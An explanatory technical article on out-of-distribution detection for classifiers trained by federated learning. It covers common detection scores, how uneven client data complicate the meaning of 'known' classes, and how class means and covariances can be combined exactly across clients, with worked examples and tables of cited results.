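# Out-of-distribution detection in federated learning when client data are private and unevenly distributed

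## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what changes when training is federated?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned. For example, several hospitals might want to train one model to read chest scans, with each hospital labelling its own scans as healthy, pneumonia or tuberculosis. They may not share scans with each other, so they train the model jointly and exchange only its numerical weights, which is called federated learning. If a patient later arrives with a lung disease that no hospital labelled, the model can only choose among the three labels, all of which are wrong. The doctors need a warning that the scan fits nothing in the training data and that a person should look at it.

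In their survey *Federated Learning with New Knowledge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observe that most federated systems assume a fixed set of data and tasks. They list new diseases and, for self-driving cars, unfamiliar roads among the changes that federated systems meet after training.

### Why a classifier is confident about the unknown

For every input $x$ a neural classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$ into probabilities:

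$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". The exponential also magnifies small differences, so a class whose logit is 3 higher than another's gets about twenty times the probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave the predicted digit an average probability of 91%. They warned that a diagnostic model with this fault would fail without prompting a doctor to check the result.

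Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it only teaches the model to tell the known classes apart. An input far from the boundary on the pneumonia side gets a high pneumonia probability even if it resembles no pneumonia scan. In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrated this with a three-way classifier trained on three clusters of points in two dimensions. The classifier was highly confident in regions far from all three clusters.

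### New classes and changed appearances

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey whose terms later surveys adopted, distinguishes two ways an input can differ from the training data. Semantic shift introduces new classes, while covariate shift changes how the inputs look but keeps the classes the same. The unlabelled lung disease is a semantic shift, and ordinary pneumonia imaged with a new make of scanner is a covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent and illustrates them with a bicycle that a driving system has no category for and familiar traffic seen at night.

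OOD detection usually concerns semantic shift, meaning inputs from new classes. A good model should still recognise pneumonia in an image from a new scanner, a separate goal called OOD generalisation. *FOOGD* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a federated method that pursues both goals, makes the same distinction. The distinction is a convention, though, and it is least secure in medicine. Yang and colleagues point out that in high-risk work such as medical image classification, users may want a model to refuse any input that differs from its training data, even if it belongs to a known class.

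Open-set recognition is an older name for nearly the same task as OOD detection. A classifier must label inputs from known classes correctly and reject inputs from unknown ones. Yang and colleagues regard the two as generally interchangeable for classification problems. They differ mostly in convention. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split a single dataset, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and treating the other four as unknown. Researchers in OOD detection treat one whole dataset as known and others that share no classes with it as unknown. Researchers in open-set recognition also discourage the use of extra training data, which rules out some of the methods described later. A 2024 survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, groups the two as tasks in which the model must also tell several known classes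 apart.

### Scores, thresholds and two ways of grading them

Almost every detector computes a single number for each input, the detection score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \ge \lambda$, the detector accepts the input as in-distribution (ID), meaning it comes from one of the known classes. Otherwise it rejects the input as OOD. Developers commonly set $\lambda$ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, which requires no OOD examples.

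Suppose a detector gives four ID scans the scores 9, 8, 6 and 3, and four OOD scans the scores 7, 4, 2 and 1. The ID scan scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one ID scan and one OOD scan. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is that fraction, about 81%, and calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Random scores would give 50% and perfect separation 100%.

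FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the ID inputs, so lower is better. With four ID scans, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, which puts the threshold at 3. It then also accepts the OOD scans with scores 7 and 4, so FPR95 is 50%. A few low-scoring ID inputs can change FPR95 a lot. If the lowest ID score had been 5 instead of 3, FPR95 would have halved to 25%, while AUROC would have risen only to 87.5%.

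Papers define FPR95 differently. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses the definition above. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines it as the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. FPR95 figures are therefore not comparable across the two definitions, but AUROC is the same under either convention.

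### Scores from a finished model

The simplest detectors are post-hoc scores, which are computed from a trained classifier without changing it. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP), $S(x) = \max_c p_c(x)$. If the logits for a scan are 5 for pneumonia, 2 for tuberculosis and 1 for healthy, their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5, so the MSP is 148.4/158.5, or 0.936. MSP is a poor measure of confidence, as the experiment with noise showed, but it still tends to be lower for unknown inputs than for known ones. Using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 95% when separating CIFAR-10 images from pictures of scenes, even though the average MSP on the scenes was 72%.

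Liang and colleagues widened the gap with a method they named ODIN. It divides all logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score:

$$S(x;T) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

The detection score is $S(\tilde{x};T)$. At $T = 1000$, the logits 5, 2 and 1 give a maximum probability of 0.334, barely above one third. The score then depends almost entirely on the gap between the top logit and the average logit, and it no longer saturates near 1. Shifting the pixels tends to raise the score more for ID images than for OOD images. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% against cropped images from Tiny ImageNet, another photograph collection. Liang and colleagues tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000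 held-out images from each OOD dataset, but found that the choice of OOD images for tuning hardly mattered.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, dropped the softmax and used the energy:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

The detection score is the negative energy $-E(x)$, usually with $T = 1$. For the logits 5, 2 and 1, it is the natural logarithm of 158.5, which is 5.07. Subtracting 4 from each logit gives 1, −2 and −3. MSP is still 0.936, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but the negative energy drops to 1.07. Energy therefore reflects the overall level of the logits, which MSP ignores. That level is informative because training raises the logits of familiar inputs. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies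 of 11.19 and 7.11.

The energy score lowered average FPR95 across six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on images of textures. *TriScore* (2026) still uses the energy formula but first subtracts from each logit its average over ID data, because some classes tend to have high logits whatever the input.

Two further scores ignore the logits and look at features, the vector $h(x)$ that the network computes just before its final layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. From the training data they compute a mean $\mu_c$ for every class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

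$$S(x) = \max_c\; -\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for less in directions where features vary widely. The classes share one matrix because a single class usually has too few examples for a reliable matrix of its own, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. The full method of Lee and colleagues also shifts the pixels as ODIN does and combines scores from several layers. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown, the full method detected 96.4% of OOD images at the usual threshold, compared with 54.5% for the plain distance.

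The nearest-neighbour score does without the Gaussian clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on learned features and found that they were not normally distributed. Their method stores the features of all training samples, scaled to length one, and measures how far a new input lies from the $k$-th closest of them:

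$$S(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad z(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert_2}$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored vector, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) still uses this detector and sets its threshold at a chosen quantile of the distances within the reference data.

Sun and colleagues also compared all five scores on the same kind of network, trained on CIFAR-10. The averages in the table cover five OOD datasets, and the last two columns give the results for two of them, SVHN (house numbers) and Places365 (scenes).

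| Score | Average AUROC (%) | Average FPR95 (%) | FPR95, house numbers (%) | FPR95, scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.9 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| ODIN | 93.0 | 38.4 | 53.8 | 43.4 |
| Energy | 93.1 | 38.0 | 54.4 | 42.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 86.5 | 37.9 | 9.2 | 83.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.6 | 29.2 | 28.0 | 47.8 |

The nearest-neighbour score does best on average in a comparison run by its inventors. But averages can hide large differences between tests. The Mahalanobis score was the best of the five at rejecting house numbers and the worst at rejecting scenes, so a ranking of detectors depends heavily on which unknown inputs the testers chose.

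### Training with outliers

Other methods change the training itself, so that the model learns to be unsure about inputs outside its classes. In outlier exposure, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich add a second dataset of images that belong to none of the classes, and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda_{\text{OE}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\big[H(\mathcal{U};\,p(x'))\big]$$

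The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the cross-entropy $H$ between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the model's output, which is smallest when the model gives every class the same probability. The weight $\lambda_{\text{OE}}$ was 0.5 for images. Training with a huge collection of web pictures as outliers raised the average AUROC of MSP on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 97.8%. The test outliers came from different sources than the training outliers, so the gain did not come from memorising the training outliers. A classifier of house numbers, trained with only natural photographs as outliers, also learned to reject emojis.

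Du and colleagues replaced the real outliers with virtual outliers, synthetic feature vectors that the training procedure makes for itself. Their method, virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), fits the same class means and shared covariance as the Mahalanobis score and refreshes them as training goes on. It then draws vectors from each class's Gaussian and keeps only those with a likelihood below a small limit, the ones at the fringe of the cloud. The final layer turns each kept vector $v$ into logits, from which an energy follows. A small extra network $\phi$ converts the energy into a probability of being ID, $q = 1/(1+e^{\phi(E)})$, and the added loss is

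$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[-\log(1-q(v))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log q(x)\big]$$

In effect, the model learns to distinguish real features from fringe features while it continues to learn its main task. Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on models that locate objects in photographs. With one standard dataset as ID and everyday scenes from another as OOD, VOS had an FPR95 of 47.5%, compared with 56.9% for the energy score on a normally trained model.

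### One round of federated training

All these methods were developed in work where one party held all the training data. In federated learning, many clients (here, the hospitals) hold private data, and a server combines what they send. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg).

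A round of FedAvg begins with the server holding the current weights $w_t$. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends each of them a copy. Every selected client then trains on its own data in the usual way. It splits the data into small batches, computes for each batch the gradient of the loss, and moves the weights a small step against it. After a set number of passes over its data, client $k$ sends its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$ back to the server. The samples themselves stay where they are. Finally the server takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its $n_k$ samples out of a total of $n$:

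$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Suppose three hospitals train on 600, 300 and 100 scans, and one model weight ends up at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. The server sets that weight to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, does the same for all the other weights, and starts the next round. Some federated work uses a plain average instead, and Wang and colleagues write FedAvg this way. The smallest hospital would then have as much influence as the largest.

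Averaging two neural networks can produce a working one when both start training from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images. The average had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier when both started from the same random weights, but it performed badly when they started from different ones. FedAvg meets this condition by giving all clients the same starting weights in each round.

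After federated training, every client can hold a copy of the same classifier and use it to compute MSP, ODIN or energy scores locally. Other detectors use class means, a shared covariance or stored features, which must be computed from training data that are spread across the clients.

### How client data differ

Clients hold whatever data they happen to collect, so their datasets rarely follow one common distribution. Such data are usually called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues define the term using the loss. If samples were assigned to clients at random, each client's average loss would equal the whole federation's in expectation, but with non-IID data it can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the federation's loss.

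Two forms of uneven distribution matter most for detection. Under label skew, clients hold different mixes of classes, as when one hospital runs a tuberculosis ward and another has hardly seen a case. Under feature shift, the same class looks different from client to client, perhaps because hospitals use different scanners. Feature shift is covariate shift between clients. Label skew needs more care because, in its extreme form, a client has no examples of a class. If one hospital has no tuberculosis cases but others have plenty, tuberculosis is a locally unseen class for that hospital. The new lung disease is a globally unseen class because no client has examples of it.

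Researchers mostly simulate label skew by splitting a public dataset among clients. For each class, they draw the clients' shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive fractions that add up to one. A smaller value of its parameter α makes the shares more uneven. With ten clients, the average share is 10% whatever the value of α. At α = 10, the shares have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so every client gets a similar share of every class. At α = 0.1, the standard deviation is 21 points, and one or two clients typically get most of a class while the rest get almost none of it.

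One common response to uneven clients is to share only part of the model. In *Turning the Curse of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning into a Blessing*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023) split the classifier into a feature extractor, which the server still averages, and a personalised head, a final layer that each client keeps. Each client learns only the classes it has seen. A hospital without tuberculosis cases would have a head for pneumonia and healthy scans, so its MSP or energy would be computed from two logits, while a neighbouring hospital might use three. The same tuberculosis scan can then get quite different detection scores at the two hospitals, and federated studies differ on whether the first hospital should reject it.

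## Whose classes count as known when clients hold different ones?

Suppose two clients train an image classifier together. Client A has photographs of cats and dogs, client B has photographs of trucks and ships, and neither has any of frogs. After training, client A receives a picture of a truck and a picture of a frog. Both classes are new to client A, but trucks are only locally unseen because client B trained on them, while frogs are globally unseen because neither client did.

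Most researchers would reject the frog, but they disagree about the truck because they start from different lists of known classes.

| Classes that count as known | Truck at client A | Frog at client A |
|---|---|---|
| Those in client A's own training data | Reject | Reject |
| Those in any client's training data | Accept and label as a truck | Reject |
| One list for which every client has training data | Accept and label as a truck, but client A would need trucks of its own | Reject |
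| Those that some client has labelled, when clients also train on unlabelled images | Accept and label as a truck | Group with similar images as a new class, if the unlabelled images include frogs |

### Known to the client or known to the federation

Yu and colleagues defined known classes separately for each client in their 2023 method, FOSTER, which trains each client to reject synthetic examples of the classes it lacks. Each client has its own label set for both training and testing, so only cats and dogs count as known for client A. Other clients' classes serve as natural outliers, and Yu and colleagues argue that they are useful for training because they probably resemble a client's own data more closely than an unrelated outlier dataset would. Under this definition, most of the federation's classes can be OOD for a single client. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, each of 100 clients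 held three of the ten classes and had seven to reject. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, each client held ten and had 90 to reject.

Liao and colleagues took the opposite view in 2024 with FOOGD, which models how the whole federation's data are distributed. They want a detector to reject only classes that no client holds, so they regard rejecting another client's class as a mistake. They note that FOSTER works differently, yet they cite the FOSTER paper when giving the federation-wide definition in their introduction. The survey by Wang and colleagues contains a similar mismatch. It defines OOD data relative to everything the clients held at earlier times, but lists FOSTER as the state of the art, with an AUROC of 90.9% on CIFAR-10. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "federated OOD detection" which definition applies.

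Under the survey's definition, the list of known classes can also grow. If a third client joins with labelled frog data and the federation trains on them, frogs become known at client A too, even though client A's data have not changed. Under the local definition, frogs would remain OOD at client A until it collected frog data itself.

The federation-wide view is hard to apply during training because no client can check its outliers against the other clients' data. *FOCoOp* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for pretrained models that match images with text. Each client learns "OOD prompts", which are text-like vectors meant to match none of its own images. Client A has only cats and dogs, so one of its OOD prompts could describe trucks. If other clients adopted that prompt, they would reject client B's ordinary images of trucks. The server therefore looks for OOD prompts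 that lie close to the prompts for known classes, and uses them to improve the known-class prompts instead of treating them as OOD.

Local rejection can also be a step towards a shared model. In *FedOS* (2022), each client uses artificial samples to train its model to label classes it lacks as "unknown", and the server then combines the models. This is meant to stabilise training when clients hold very few classes; at α = 0.01, many have only one. While client A, which has no trucks, trains locally, "unknown" is the right answer for a truck, but the combined model should still recognise it.

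### One list of classes for everyone

Two papers avoid the disagreement by assuming that all clients know the same classes, so no class is locally unseen. *FedOSS* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2023) gives every client training data for the same $K$ known diseases, then tests a single global model on those diseases and on an extra class, $K+1$, which contains all unknown diseases. *FedPD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption and separates the weights for known classes from those for unknown ones before averaging. This assumption could suit hospitals that all treat the same common diseases and want a warning about rare ones.

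The FedOSS experiments fit this assumption only loosely, because the clients share a list of labels but some may have almost no examples of a class on it. Zhu and colleagues divided medical images among 8 or 16 clients using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5. If the shares of each class among eight clients follow that distribution, about one client in five receives less than 1% of any given class. Their blood cell dataset averages about 1,500 training images per class, so 1% is about 15 images.

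The assumption also matters for how FedOSS makes outliers. It makes them from known samples that some clients' personal classifiers label correctly and others do not, because such samples should lie near a class boundary. But a classifier that had never seen a truck would get almost every truck wrong, while client B's classifier would get most of them right. Even a typical truck would then count as a boundary case, because the disagreement would depend on which client had trucks rather than on how unusual the picture was.

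### Unseen classes in unlabelled data

*Towards Unbiased Training in Federated Open-world Semi-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) studies clients that have some labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Some classes occur only among the unlabelled images. The paper's method, FedoSSL, sorts images from these classes into new groups rather than rejecting them.

They use "locally unseen" and "globally unseen" in a different sense. They call a class locally unseen if it occurs in the unlabelled data of several clients, and globally unseen if it occurs in the unlabelled data of only one. Frogs would be locally unseen if clients A and B both had unlabelled frogs, and globally unseen if only client A had them. Neither term covers a class that no client has.

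Zhang and colleagues drew the distinction because they expected a model to learn a class faster when several clients contribute to it. With ten clients on CIFAR-10, FedoSSL classified 90.7% of images from locally unseen classes correctly, but only 59.7% from the globally unseen class. A simpler federated method had a wider gap, with 89.4% and 42.0%. However, the experiment as described does not match the definition, because every client receives the single "globally unseen" class but only one of the three "locally unseen" classes. The gap could therefore come from the difficulty of the chosen class, so it is weak evidence that cooperation between clients improves accuracy.

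In *FedOpenMatch*, a later framework for partly labelled data, "outliers" are unlabelled images from categories missing from the labelled set. An image can therefore be an outlier even if the clients have thousands of others like it.

### Which definition suits which use

Yu and colleagues mention voice authorisation and autonomous driving as security-sensitive uses of federated learning. These uses need different definitions of OOD. A phone that unlocks for its owner's voice should reject every other voice, including those of people whose phones took part in training, so it should treat any locally unseen class as OOD. A car that has never encountered a snowplough should still recognise one if other cars in the federation have learned to.

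Whether the detector should reject an input also depends on which labels the model can give. If client A uses a personalised head with only two outputs, cat and dog, the detector should reject a truck because either label would be wrong. A shared head with four outputs can label the truck correctly, so rejecting it would waste what client B contributed. Likewise, at the hospital without tuberculosis cases, the detector should refer a tuberculosis scan to a doctor if the model is personal, but let a shared model diagnose it. Since patients with tuberculosis can turn up at any hospital, the shared model seems the better choice there. A personal model is safer where inputs from other clients' classes are rare or unwelcome.

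Personal models can look much better than they are for this purpose, because researchers often test them on the client's own mix of classes. In the FOOGD experiments on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, FedAvg reached 68.0% accuracy, while FedRoD, which adds a personal classifier to the shared one, reached 91.2%. But each client's test images followed the same uneven class mix as its training data, so the comparison doesn't show how well either model would handle a truck at client A. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) divides ten classes among 20 clients at α = 0.3 and α = 0.1, and measures adaptation to local data separately from recognition across all classes.

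### The same detector under different tests

A small calculation shows how much the definition can change a result. Suppose client A tests two detectors on equal numbers of pets (its cats and dogs), trucks and frogs. The first detector was trained to reject locally unseen classes. Its training included trucks but not frogs, so it scores every pet above every frog, and every frog above every truck. The second was trained on the whole federation's classes, so it gives trucks the same range of scores as pets, and scores both above every frog. Their AUROCs are as follows.

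| Detector | Trucks and frogs both count as OOD | Only frogs count as OOD | Test contains no trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reject locally unseen classes | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Trained on the whole federation's classes | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The first detector's scores stay the same, but its performance drops from perfect to chance when trucks count as known. Trucks then make up half of the known inputs, and every truck scores below every frog. FPR95 rises from 0% to 100% because accepting 95% of the known inputs means accepting most of the trucks, and therefore all the frogs.

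In the last column the two detectors look equally good, and most published tests resemble that column. In the main FOSTER results, the ID images come from each client's own classes and the OOD images come from outside collections, such as textures and scenes. In the FOOGD tests, each client's ID images follow its training mix, and all clients share the same outside OOD images. Liao and colleagues also tested FOCoOp on outside images, even in a setting where no two clients shared a class. These tests measure how well the detectors reject frogs but not how they handle trucks. The FedOSS test evaluates one global model on all the known classes, so the scores would fall if the model rejected a class because a client had hardly any examples of it.

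Tests with outside images can still show whether locally unseen classes make good training outliers. FOSTER should benefit most when clients are very different, since each client then lacks more classes. Liao and colleagues ran FOSTER in their FOOGD comparison and reported that it detects better when clients are more uneven. Their CIFAR-100 results support this, with an AUROC of 75.4% at α = 0.1 (more uneven) and 65.5% at α = 5. Their CIFAR-10 results show the opposite, with 77.4% at α = 0.1 and 86.2% at α = 5.

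### Odd samples and odd clients

Other federated studies use similar language for unfamiliar clients rather than single unfamiliar images. *Beyond the Federation* (2024) deals with "out-of-federation" clients, which took no part in training and whose data may follow a different distribution. In one test, the model predicts patient mortality from hospital records. The model is meant to work well for such clients, so rejecting their data would defeat the purpose. *Gains* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) considers clients that join later. Its method detects whether a new client brings new knowledge and then adapts the global model to it.

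The term can also refer to a whole task. In *Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning* (2026), an "out-of-distribution detector" identifies when a client has moved on to a new set of classes. On CIFAR-100 it identified every change from the third task onwards, but made some errors at the second task when clients held very few of its classes. A change of task affects many images at once, so this accuracy doesn't show how well the detector would identify a single image from an unfamiliar class.

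Wang and colleagues sort clients into those with only old knowledge, those with only new knowledge and those with both. A single decision could cover all the data of a client with only new knowledge, but a client with both needs a decision for each sample.

A client can also look unusual when all its samples come from known classes. Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier method that gives less weight to client models far from the average, which they call "out-of-distribution models". If most clients in a federation had only animals, client B's model could be far from the average, although trucks and ships are known classes. Client A's model might be close to the average even when client A receives its first frog.

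## Which centralised detectors need data that nobody in a federation can see?

Each client in a federation can read only its own samples, and the server can read only what the clients send, so nobody can read the whole training set. The table lists what each detector needs besides the model, assuming the detector should accept every class that any client holds.

| Detector | What it needs besides the model | Who holds that | Can a summary replace it? |
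|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, energy, ODIN | A threshold (ODIN also needs a temperature and a pixel shift) | Clients hold the ID samples for setting it | No training data to replace |
| Mahalanobis | A mean for each class and one shared covariance | Spread across the clients | Yes, exactly, by adding up sums from the clients |
| Nearest neighbour | Features of individual training samples | Spread across the clients | Only approximately |
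| Outlier exposure | Examples from outside the known classes | Often nobody in the federation | Synthetic outliers are a partial substitute |
| VOS | Class means and a shared covariance, refreshed during training, with enough samples to estimate them | Spread across the clients | Yes for the means and covariance, but clients must send new sums as the model changes |

### Scores that need only the model

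A client can run MSP, energy or ODIN with only its copy of the trained model and a threshold. Choosing one threshold for the whole federation is a separate problem because the ID samples are private.

Some feature-based scores also need no training data. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that feature-based detectors often require training data, which may be unavailable for privacy reasons. Their method uses the classifier to find the part of feature space that matters for the known classes, then projects an input's features onto it and measures how much the projection loses.

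### Combining means and covariances exactly

*ReMaD* (2026), a method for adapting large pretrained models, computes the class means and shared covariance for the Mahalanobis score in a single pass over the training set. In a federation, each client would make that pass over its own data and the server would combine the results.

The server can average the means, weighting each by its client's sample count. Combining covariances is more complicated, but Zhu and colleagues proved an exact rule for it in their 2023 FedOSS paper. They apply the rule to synthetic unknown samples, although it holds for any vectors.

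Suppose client $k$ has $n_k$ feature vectors $x_{k,i}$ with mean $m_k$ and covariance

$$V_k = \frac{1}{n_k-1}\sum_i (x_{k,i}-m_k)(x_{k,i}-m_k)^\top$$

Multiplying out the brackets and rearranging gives

$$\sum_i x_{k,i}x_{k,i}^\top = (n_k-1)V_k + n_k\,m_k m_k^\top$$

The server can therefore work out the sum on the left from the client's count, mean and covariance. It adds these sums over all clients. The same identity holds for the combined data, with $n$ samples, mean $m$ and covariance $V$, so the server can solve for $V$:

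$$m = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}m_k, \qquad V = \frac{1}{n-1}\Big[\sum_k (n_k-1)V_k + \sum_k n_k\,m_k m_k^\top - n\,m m^\top\Big]$$

The last two terms in the bracket equal $\sum_k n_k(m_k-m)(m_k-m)^\top$, which measures how far the clients' means lie from the overall mean. The combined covariance therefore includes the spread within each client and the spread between clients.

For example, suppose the features are one-dimensional, and one client has {1, 3} while another has {7, 9}. Their means are 2 and 8, each has a variance of 2, and the overall mean is 5. The spread within clients contributes 2 + 2 = 4 to the bracket, and the spread between them contributes 2 × 9 + 2 × 9 = 36. Dividing 40 by 3 gives a pooled variance of 13.33, which matches a direct calculation from the four numbers.

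Averaging the two local variances gives only 2, because it leaves out the distance between the clients' means. A detector with the correct mean of 5 but a variance of 2 would place the first client's feature value of 1 about 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, although it is an ordinary training example. With the pooled variance, the same value is only 1.1 standard deviations away.

### When averaging the covariances is good enough

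The missing spread matters only if the two clients' features belong to the same class. If both sets are pneumonia scans from hospitals with different scanners, 13.33 is the right variance for the class. If {1, 3} are pneumonia scans and {7, 9} are tuberculosis scans, the Mahalanobis score uses the spread around each class's own mean. That variance is 2 for both classes, so averaging the local variances gives the right value. Averaging therefore fails under feature shift but can work when clients differ only in which classes they hold.

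Clients can cover both cases by sending sums for each class. Turazza, Picone and Mamei (2026), in *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family*, use this approach to build classifiers in a single exchange between clients and server. Each client sends the number of samples and the sum of the features for every class, plus one matrix that adds up $xx^\top$ over all its samples. The server adds these across clients to get the class counts $N_c$, the class means $\mu_c$ and the total matrix $B$. With $N$ samples and $K$ classes, the shared covariance is

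$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N-K}\Big(B - \sum_c N_c\,\mu_c\mu_c^\top\Big)$$

In the example, $B$ is 1 + 9 + 49 + 81 = 140. If all four features belong to one class, the formula gives (140 − 100)/3 = 13.33. If they belong to two classes, it gives (140 − 8 − 128)/2 = 2.

These sums are the same however the samples are divided among the clients, so one of the classifiers that Turazza and colleagues built from them had the same 86.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. FedAvg's accuracy after 50 rounds ranged from 77.4% at α = 0.05 to 91.5% at α = 0.5. But exact statistics can't compensate for features poorly suited to the task. On house numbers, the same classifier reached only 62.2%, below FedAvg at all three settings.

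With 512 features, the matrix has 262,144 entries, almost half of them duplicates because it is symmetric. Turazza and colleagues shrink the matrix by having all clients compress their features with the same random projection. An earlier method, *Capture Global Feature Statistics for One-Shot Federated Learning* (2025), also computes global means and covariances from client sums. The class counts could reveal which labels a client holds, so both methods use secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the totals.

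In *Covariances for Free* (2024), clients send class means and counts instead of matrices, and the server estimates the covariance from how much the means vary. The mean of $n$ samples has $1/n$ the variance of a single sample, so multiplying the variance of the means by $n$ recovers the variance of the samples. This assumes that a class has the same distribution at every client. In the example, the means 2 and 8 would give a variance of 36 instead of 13.33, because the estimate treats a real difference between the clients as random variation. The exact sums from 2025 and 2026 don't need this assumption.

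### Mahalanobis detection in a federation

Nogami, Tamura and Tanaka (2025), in *Federated Learning with Reservoir State Analysis for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, tested a federated Mahalanobis detector on anomaly detection, a related task in which the training data are all normal and have no classes. Their detector looks for faults in measurements such as server loads or satellite telemetry. Its features come from a recurrent network with fixed random weights, so all clients compute them in the same way.

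Each client sums $xx^\top$ over its normal data and sends the resulting matrix to the server. The server adds the matrices together, adds a small constant to the diagonal to keep the inversion stable, and inverts the result. The score treats the mean as zero, so clients don't send means. Nogami and colleagues compared this detector with a centralised one and with a version that combines the clients' models by FedAvg, using 24 clients.

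| Data | Centralised AUROC (%) | Summed matrices (%) | FedAvg version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines at an internet company | 85.2 | 85.2 | 67.5 |
| Satellite telemetry | 65.9 | 65.9 | 64.1 |
| Servers at eBay | 83.6 | 83.6 | 67.5 |

The summed version matches the centralised one because they are mathematically the same detector. As the number of clients grew on the eBay data, the summed version's performance stayed the same, while the FedAvg version's got worse.

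The result should also hold for image classifiers with several classes, since the sums for each class are just as exact. The main condition is that all clients use the same feature extractor. Clients should compute the sums after training ends, because every update to the extractor changes the features and invalidates the old sums. Clients can still have personalised heads, because the Mahalanobis score uses the features before the head.

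An exact federated version also has the same weaknesses as the centralised score. In centralised tests by Du and colleagues with CIFAR-10 as the known data, the Mahalanobis score averaged an AUROC of 93.3% on one network and 87.1% on another. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) attributes much of this variation between networks to the lengths of the feature vectors, which don't fit the Gaussian distributions the score assumes. It proposes normalising the features, which each client can do before computing its sums.

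### Why 50 samples are too few for 512 features

A client that computes the covariance from its own data, to avoid sending anything, may have too few samples. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in every direction of feature space, so none of these variances can be zero. But 50 samples of a class, each with 512 features, vary in at most 49 independent directions, which leaves at least 463 with zero variance.

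Two points in a plane lie on a line, so their estimated variance perpendicular to that line is zero, however widely the class really varies in that direction. Likewise, subtracting the mean from 50 samples leaves 50 vectors that add up to zero. Any one of them can be computed from the other 49, so together they span at most 49 independent directions. The estimated variance is zero in at least 463 other directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Sharing one covariance across classes helps only by adding samples, because $n$ samples from $K$ classes span at most $n-K$ independent directions.

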